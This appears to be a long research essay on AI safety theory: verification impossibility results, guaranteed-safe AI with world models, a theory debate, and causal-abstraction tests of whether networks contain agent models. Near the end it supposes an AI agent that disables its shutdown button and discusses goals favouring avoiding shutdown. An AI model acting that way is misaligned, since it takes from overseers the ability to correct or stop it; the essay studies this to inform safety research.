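The main verification theorem in *The Alignment Trap* states that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is computationally hard. The proof starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and uses a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and recognizing such formulas is coNP-complete, which in practice is about as hard as an NP-complete problem. The proof also covers tolerated error rates below 2^−m, which is one input's share of all 2^m possible inputs.

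Yao argues that society will demand error rates as low as one in a billion from powerful AI and that verifying such rates is intractable. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−m, where m is the length of the input in bits. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can easily check all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For longer inputs, a developer could test 3 billion chosen at random. If the system made no errors, she could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on inputs chosen the same way was below one in a billion. This would be expensive, but the cost wouldn't grow exponentially with the length of the input.

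The paper also claims that safe networks have measure zero, which means that a network with randomly chosen parameters has probability 0 of being safe. It counts a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and argues that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push the margin below ε. This may be true of a network whose margin is exactly ε, but not of one whose margin is 5ε. The paper notes in its proof that the margin varies continuously, so a network with margin 5ε stays safe under every small enough change. If any such network exists, safe networks do not have measure zero.

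A proof checker would have rejected this step, and Yao described a Lean verification of the core theorems as still in progress. Finite precision creates another problem, because a computer can store only finitely many networks of a given size. Any finite set has measure zero, so the unsafe networks among them have measure zero too.

**The verification trilemma.** Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once. Part of the argument relies on the NP-completeness of checking networks. Agarwal acknowledges that this part, not Rice's theorem, applies to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

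The rest of the argument is that a tractable verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an unsafe system might behave exactly like a safe one on all of them. In the paper's example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for every input above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tries no input there can't tell them apart.

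However, the paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that only tries inputs could try 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The argument is therefore wrong about verifiers that can read the parameters, and better suited to an outside auditor who can only send questions to a model and doesn't know where it might fail. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, but in that case a polynomial-time procedure could settle the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

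Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network layer by layer, gives a guaranteed lower limit on the output. It certified a region covering 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. This shows that the method is sound and fast but incomplete. It doesn't confirm the trilemma, because another method could check this network completely. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so checking it at the corners of every piece would show almost immediately whether it ever falls below 0.5.

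**The computability argument.** Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. To address the objection that real computers are finite, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

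The paper concedes that any single finite structure can be decided by exhaustive search, although the worst cases are PSPACE-hard and so at least as hard as NP-complete problems. A developer usually needs a certificate only for the machines she will use, not every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system may move to a new configuration, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

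That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem behind it. The theorem states that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update preserves its safety status. Suppose a program is safe if its answers are always positive numbers, and each update adds 1 to every answer, except that it turns 5 into −1. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, partly because it makes a program that always answers 5 unsafe. But a program that always answers 10 at first will always answer 11 after one update, 12 after two, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

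**The barriers to agreement.** Nayebi considers N agents, including people and AI systems, who exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs a number of bits at least proportional to:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 10 objectives, 3 agents and ε = 0.01, this formula gives about 600 bits, roughly one line of text. With a million objectives and a thousand agents, it gives 6.6 trillion bits. The true figures differ from these by a constant factor. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and advises developers to agree on a small set of objectives. The paper also contains a possibility result, since it gives algorithms that reach agreement.

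The claim that practical settings "can only be harder" is reasonable if the objectives and starting beliefs stay the same, because agents with less computing power don't gain any way of communicating that the ideal agents lack. But the lower bound shows only that some combination of objectives and beliefs is hard, so people who already share many beliefs may need far fewer messages. A stricter bound in the paper grows with the number of possible states of the world, which could be enormous, but it covers a narrower class of methods. A developer may also have a more limited goal, such as getting an AI to avoid a few disastrous actions, which doesn't require it to agree with everyone about everything.

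### Proofs that depend on a world model

None of these papers rules out building one system and proving that it is safe. A developer can choose a design that is easy to verify and discard any that her verifier can't certify. Her verifier must be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* aims for this kind of possibility result, with a certificate that holds relative to a world model. Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. In the world model, at most 100 units of water flow in per hour, and the open gates release 120. An AI that always opens the gates before the reservoir is full will then never let it overflow, and a proof checker can confirm this. But if a real storm brings 150 units per hour, the reservoir gains 30 units per hour even with the gates open, and it may overflow although the proof is correct.

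The developer could use a more cautious model that allows an inflow of 150 units per hour for up to 10 hours. The AI would then have to keep 300 units of space free at all times, which would leave less water for dry months. If the model set no limit on the inflow, no AI could pass, because no way of operating the gates would be safe in every case the model allowed.

A bound on probability has the same weakness. Suppose the proof limits the risk of an overflow to one in a billion per year while the model holds, but the river has a 1 per cent chance per year of exceeding the model's limits. The total annual risk could then be just over 1 per cent, and a better proof would barely reduce it. Historical records rule out higher probabilities only gradually. After 50 years without such a flood, an annual probability of nearly 6 per cent would still be consistent with the record at the usual 95 per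 cent level.

ARIA, the British funder for which Dalrymple had set out similar ideas, based its Safeguarded AI research programme on this approach. One intended use is balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have models they can compare with measurements. An AI that talks to people would need a world model that includes how they respond, and nobody has one with known limits on its errors.

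The real system also has to be close enough to the one in the proof. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that its training method produces a corrigible AI. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, as Zhu's theorem about very wide networks does. Real training takes larger steps, and at one point this sends the network in a different direction from the one the equations predict. The resulting AI kills everyone. The imagined proof lacks a bound on how much the step size can change the result.

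### Whether alignment research should aim at theorems

Researchers disagree about how much effort such proofs deserve. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe AI, defends a more theoretical approach in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*. She debated the question at length with Rohin Shah online.

Shah doubted that theorems could guarantee safety, though he wasn't against theory in general. He imagined a bridge designer who proves that a bridge will stand as long as the forces on it stay below K. The designer considers wind and traffic when choosing K but never thinks of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm add up, and the bridge collapses because of it. Shah argued that in a complicated environment, one often can't prove anything without making unrealistic assumptions.

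Kosoy replied that a good model would have included resonance even if the designer had never heard of it, because resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion. A proof that the bridge withstands every pattern of outside forces below K would have covered rhythmic pushes too. She considered this one of the main reasons to use theory, since a designer needs reasonable assumptions but not a list of everything that could go wrong. Her answer is strong for bridges because engineers know the equations that govern them, but it is weaker for a network that interacts with people, because no comparable equations describe how people will behave.

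Kosoy also accepted that assumptions about the physical world are often false. She suggested calculating how much violating an assumption would affect the result, then using other evidence to check that the actual violation is small enough. In her view, confidence in safety comes from theory and tests together, and theory matters more when the stakes are high and the project is new. Engineers can test parts of a Mars spacecraft on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars.

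Shah thought a less rigorous approach might be more likely to succeed, and gave the example of choosing between two machines. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether there were more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreporting each flip. The other is perfect, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. Trying to build the perfect one gives 75 per cent, if you guess when you fail. Shah said the example wasn't meant as an accurate model of alignment, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. The imperfect machine also does well because its errors are random. If an opponent could see the flips and make it misreport one of them, it would be wrong whenever the split was 11 to 10, which happens about a third of the time, and you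 would do better trying to build the perfect machine.

They also disagreed about which assumptions one can state mathematically. Shah pointed out that an informal argument can assume that a human who thinks for a day will act safely, while a theorem about neural networks must be stated in terms of neural networks. Kosoy answered that one could treat the human's day of thinking as a mathematical function. Suppose a theorem shows that a network can learn any function in a certain class. If the human's function is in that class and is safe, a network that imitates the human accurately enough will be safe too. Shah expected to find some such assumption implausible, such as that the human's function belongs to the class.

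Part of this dispute can be tested. Shah predicted that any strong theorem about what networks can efficiently learn would either require impossibly large amounts of data or exclude most of the tasks on which networks succeed. Kosoy welcomed this as a falsifiable claim. She noted that similar learning methods work for images, sound, language and games, which suggests these tasks share some fairly simple property that a theorem could use.

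Shah said he would change his mind significantly if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that captured the idea without leaving the hard part to another undefined term. A program that could label any AI system safe or unsafe, and whose verdict he would trust, would have the same effect, even if it required unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, the amount of computation needed to check a finite network would no longer matter. But even if every problem in the papers on verification were solved, someone would still have to specify what the program should check.

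A participant in another discussion questioned whether a complete proof is necessary. He would be comfortable turning on an AI if its safety followed from Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another participant generalized that a theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" is most useful when people are much more confident of X than they were of the system's safety. For the dam, X is a claim about a river, which engineers can measure. For many theorems about agents, X includes the claim that a trained network has a certain kind of goal or reasons in a certain way, and the network's behaviour alone may not show whether that is true.

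## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network fits a model

Besides observing a trained network's behaviour, researchers can read every number it computes, change any of those numbers while it runs, and see how the output changes. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such experiments must show before a simple model counts as a correct description of a complicated system. It offers the most direct way so far to test whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real network, although researchers have mostly applied it to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar.

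### Two routes to the same result

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern ask when a high-level model, such as one of a person's beliefs and desires, faithfully describes the same thing as a low-level model, such as one of the person's neurons. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, and the remaining equations determine the other variables.

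One of their examples is an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can air two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model has only the winner and the vote totals of three groups. Let τ be the map that turns a low-level state into a high-level one, here by adding up votes, and let ω turn each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The basic requirement is that for every intervention i:

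τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

Airing an advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up the votes must give the same totals as airing it in the simple model, or the same probabilities for those totals if chance is involved.

The requirement covers only the interventions that the modeller chooses to list. In the election example, the list contains only the advertisements. Changing voter 3's vote is not on it, and it is unclear what that change would correspond to in a model with no variable for voter 3.

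Beckers and Halpern consider the basic requirement too weak, partly because a modeller can choose an ω that hides important differences. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. This matters for networks because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

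### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test a network with the example of one that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might first calculate S = a + b and then add c. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores S in a particular group of neurons. An interchange intervention tests this in three steps:

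1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the values of those neurons.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the neurons' values with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.

If the neurons store S, the later layers combine 9 from the source with 3 from the base, and the output is 12.

However, an output of 12 doesn't show which two numbers the network added first. Each number in this source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two raises the total by 6. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the possibilities:

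| What the neurons store | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares similar hypotheses about GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, the hypotheses are that the model has added none of the numbers yet, two of them, or all three.

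Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could try them all. If every pair matches, and every pair also matches when researchers swap the neurons thought to store c, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. For language models, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs.

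A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the swap has no effect on the adding network, the output still matches the prediction for the 6.7 per cent of pairs in which a + b is the same for both inputs. When the answer is yes or no, a useless swap can match about half the time.

An average score also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain inputs. Suppose the hypothesis fits 90 per cent of inputs perfectly, and a swap fails whenever either input comes from the other 10 per cent. The score is then 81 per cent, the same as for a hypothesis that fails at random on 19 per cent of pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore presents a method that groups inputs that can be swapped successfully with each other, and trains a classifier to recognize where the hypothesis holds.

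### Learning where a variable is

A network needn't store S in neurons of its own. Suppose one neuron holds 0.8S + 0.6c and another holds 0.8c − 0.6S. These are still the values of S and c, but in a rotated coordinate system. To insert the source's S into the base run, a researcher has to rotate the coordinates, replace S, and rotate back:

| | S | c | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
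| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 10.8 | −0.6 |
| Base with the source's S | 9 | 3 | 9.0 | −3.0 |

Both neurons change, and neither takes its value from the source run, so swapping whole neurons would never produce the right state.

Distributed alignment search finds the rotation automatically. Researchers first choose which variables to look for and how many coordinates each may occupy. An optimization procedure then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's parameters, to make the network more likely to give the output the algorithm predicts after a swap. The researchers measure the score on pairs they did not use to find the rotation.

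*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory that covers rotated variables and imperfect matches. It also notes that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with brains, weather or economies.

### Results on language models

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two networks on a task about logical relations between sentences. For example, a model has to recognize that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They compared each network with an algorithm that finds the relation between matching phrases and combines the results step by step. BERT, a language model from 2018, answered 88.5 per cent of the test questions correctly, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. An older type of network answered 46.3 per cent correctly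 and showed no such structure.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues extended the method to larger language models in 2023, as Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. They studied how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, answers questions about whether an amount of money lies between two limits, and found that it used two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the same kind of search to Llama, Meta's family of language models, and concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

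These hypotheses concern one or two intermediate variables in a narrow task. The results are good evidence that a network can contain a recognizable step of an algorithm, but they leave most of what the model does unexplained.

### When the map does the calculation

A network's representations may not be linear, so researchers might want to allow more flexible maps than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The claim that a network uses a particular algorithm is then vacuous.

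The adding network shows why. Suppose its state at some layer is different for every input, however it does the addition. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the state, calculates S, and puts S in one place and a record of the whole input in another. For the base (1, 2, 3), the swap changes S from 3 to 9 but leaves the record as (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused state, including one that makes the network output 12. The output is then correct because the map calculated the answer and the network had a state that leads to it.

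The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a newly initialized transformer, the standard design for language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Their experiments suggest that the last assumption is often unnecessary. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They hypothesized that the models use a variable for the order of the names. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter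 models learned the task, but a flexible map gave perfect scores for models of every size before training, when their parameters were random.

This result is a strong argument against relying on the score alone. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that flexible maps always succeed on new data. The maps scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences whose names did not appear in training. They had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for the names' order. A researcher can expose some false matches by testing on new kinds of input and others by running the same search on an untrained network.

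### False matches with simple maps

One reply to the critique is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, scores with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes the linear scores look more meaningful, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although small networks contain some. A stricter reply is to fix the map in advance, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does. It simplifies a network by removing some neurons and maps each remaining neuron to itself.

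Even a linear map can let a false hypothesis pass the test. Suppose the adding network has already added all three numbers by some layer. One neuron in that layer holds the total T, which later layers use. Another holds Q = a + b, which no later layer uses. A researcher who suspects that the network hasn't yet added c can use a linear map that keeps Q and replaces T with T − Q, which equals c. For the usual pair of inputs, the swap changes Q from 3 to 9 and leaves T − Q at 3. Mapping back gives T = 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

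This works for every pair, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it is false. Changing Q alone would expose the error, because the output would stay at 6. If a second idle neuron held b + c, a similar map would give a perfect score to the hypothesis that the network has not yet added a. The same layer would then fit two incompatible descriptions. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem is general, since many algorithms can fit the same network.

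Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call a false match of this type a parasite feature. It combines a direction in the network's state that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. They imagine giving an English language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A map that mixes this neuron with the direction for singular and plural can make it seem that a subject's gender controls whether the model writes "is" or "are". They also found parasite features in real pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

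Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which an intervention works through a normally inactive part of the network. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a part is not inherently a problem, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues. That may be right if the aim is to control the output, but a high score is not enough to show how the network reaches its decisions when nobody intervenes.

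### What a model of an agent would contain

Most theorems about agents need a model with at least three variables: what the agent believes, what it wants, and what it chooses. The choice must depend on the other two in the way the theorem assumes, for example by maximizing expected reward. A researcher would look for the first two variables inside the network and swap each one separately.

Suppose an AI agent is sorting files and can disable its shutdown button. In the base run, it has a task that it can finish only by continuing to run, and it believes the button works. In one source run, its task ends with shutdown. In another, it has read that the button is disconnected. A model based on Thornley's Theorem 1, in which the agent meets the theorem's conditions and can also press the button itself, makes these predictions:

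| Inserted into the base run | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Disables the button |
| The preference for stopping | Presses the button |
| The belief that the button is disconnected | Has no reason to touch the button |
| Both | Has no reason to touch the button |

This experiment, like varying the agent's task, could separate a preference from a habit if the swaps changed the intended variables and not just the output. The same variables should also explain other choices, such as whether the agent takes a shortcut that would end its run early. A variable that affects many choices is harder to explain as a parasite feature.

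Finding these variables would probably be much harder than finding a sum. Researchers can calculate a + b, so they know what output to expect after a swap, but they have no similarly clear value for how much an agent wants to finish sorting files. A low score could then mean that the network isn't this kind of agent, that the researcher chose the wrong layer, or that the map was too simple.

### Definitions and measures of agency

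*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a robot's charger is on its left, and the robot goes left. If someone moved the charger to the right and the robot learned of this, it would go right if it were an agent, but not if it were a machine that always turns left.

Whether a neural network counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes its training. The finished network that steered a mouse through mazes did not fully adapt when researchers moved the cheese, but training a new network with the cheese on the left would probably have produced one that went left. Training and running the network, taken together, could count as an agent even if the finished network alone did not. Theorem 1 concerns the finished system, since it assumes the agent looks ahead to the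 consequences of each action.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a score for how well a goal, written as a utility function, predicts a system's choices. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that reaches that level. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than uniform random guessing does.

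Take a mouse that chooses between left and right, with cheese on a side that varies at random and that it can see. The best possible score is 1 bit per choice:

| Mouse | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "be on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 97 per cent of the time | 0.81 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the cheese 97 per cent of the time | 0.81 | 0 |

The second mouse finds the cheese half the time, which the measure correctly counts as accidental. The third row shows that the score reflects how well the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, whether the mouse pursues the goal or works against it.

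If nobody knows the goal, a researcher can calculate the score for a range of goals and take the highest. This has the same weakness as an unrestricted map, since some goal nearly always fits after the fact, so the researcher has to limit the range before looking at the results. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and doubts that looking for goals inside a network avoids the difficulty. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

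That conclusion is a problem for sorting all systems into agents and non-agents, but it matters less for applying a theorem, because the theorem already specifies what kind of goal the agent must have. Researchers can ask whether goals of that kind predict the system's new choices better than a list of its habits does.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a model of that environment. The paper argues that this model must be encoded in the agent's internal activity, because that activity determines its behaviour.

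The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action in a certain state produces a flash of light 30 per cent of the time, and the agent can repeat it 100 times. The agent is offered two goals, to get at most k flashes or to get more than k. When k is 29, more than 29 flashes is the more likely result, so a competent agent chooses that goal. When k is 30, at most 30 is more likely, so the agent switches. The switch shows that the probability is about 30 per cent. Similar choices involving other states and actions reveal the rest of the model.

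The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it fully. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible success rate on goals with many steps. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to cases with randomness.

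The original theorem also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state. This rules out a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, which is the state that matters most for the shutdown theorems. An agent might have an accurate model of everything it can try repeatedly but a poor model of what happens when it is switched off.

Even where the theorem applies, it supports only part of an agent model. It shows that an observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the network stores those probabilities in one place or looks them up when it decides. Similarly, an observer can tell from the adding network's answers that it adds correctly, but not whether it adds a and b first. The theorem also assumes that the agent is given its goals, so it doesn't show what an agent will pursue when nobody gives it one.

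### What a good score would establish

Suppose researchers found variables for beliefs, goals and choices in a network, got a high score with a linear map, and ruled out parasite features. These results would be much better evidence than behaviour alone that the network chooses actions because of what it expects them to achieve. They would directly support the assumption in Thornley's theorems that the agent looks ahead, and the assumption in the power-seeking theorems that the network pursues a goal.

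The score would not support the assumption that training selects goals evenly, because that assumption concerns all the networks that training might have produced and the score describes only one. If researchers could read the network's actual goal, however, they could calculate directly whether it favours avoiding shutdown, without counting possible goals.

Interchange interventions are hard to use on a goal that training has fixed, because they can insert only values that some input produces. They work for a task in the prompt, since another prompt can contain a different task. But if a network has the same goal for every input, no source run contains a different value to insert. Researchers could try to take one from another network, but the two networks may represent their goals differently. The method is therefore better suited to goals that people assign than to the unassigned goals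 that are the main worry.

The size of the remaining error also matters, because errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent model predicts 95 per cent of a network's choices and its errors are independent, it predicts every choice in a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time. Theorem 3 is about how much a patient agent would sacrifice to influence its shutdown, which involves plans over many steps. A model that predicts single choices well could therefore still be too inaccurate for the theorem to apply to the network.

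A good score also covers only the inputs and swaps that the researchers tried. In the theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, a map built from interchange interventions is undefined for any state that no input produces. In practice the score covers even less, because researchers can run only a small sample of inputs. Suppose they test an agent on thousands of office tasks, none of which gives it real access to its shutdown button, and the agent model fits perfectly. They could then use Theorem 1 to predict what the agent would do with real access. But that prediction assumes that the same variables would still control its choices, and the score would not reflect any part of the network that becomes active only when the agent has real access.
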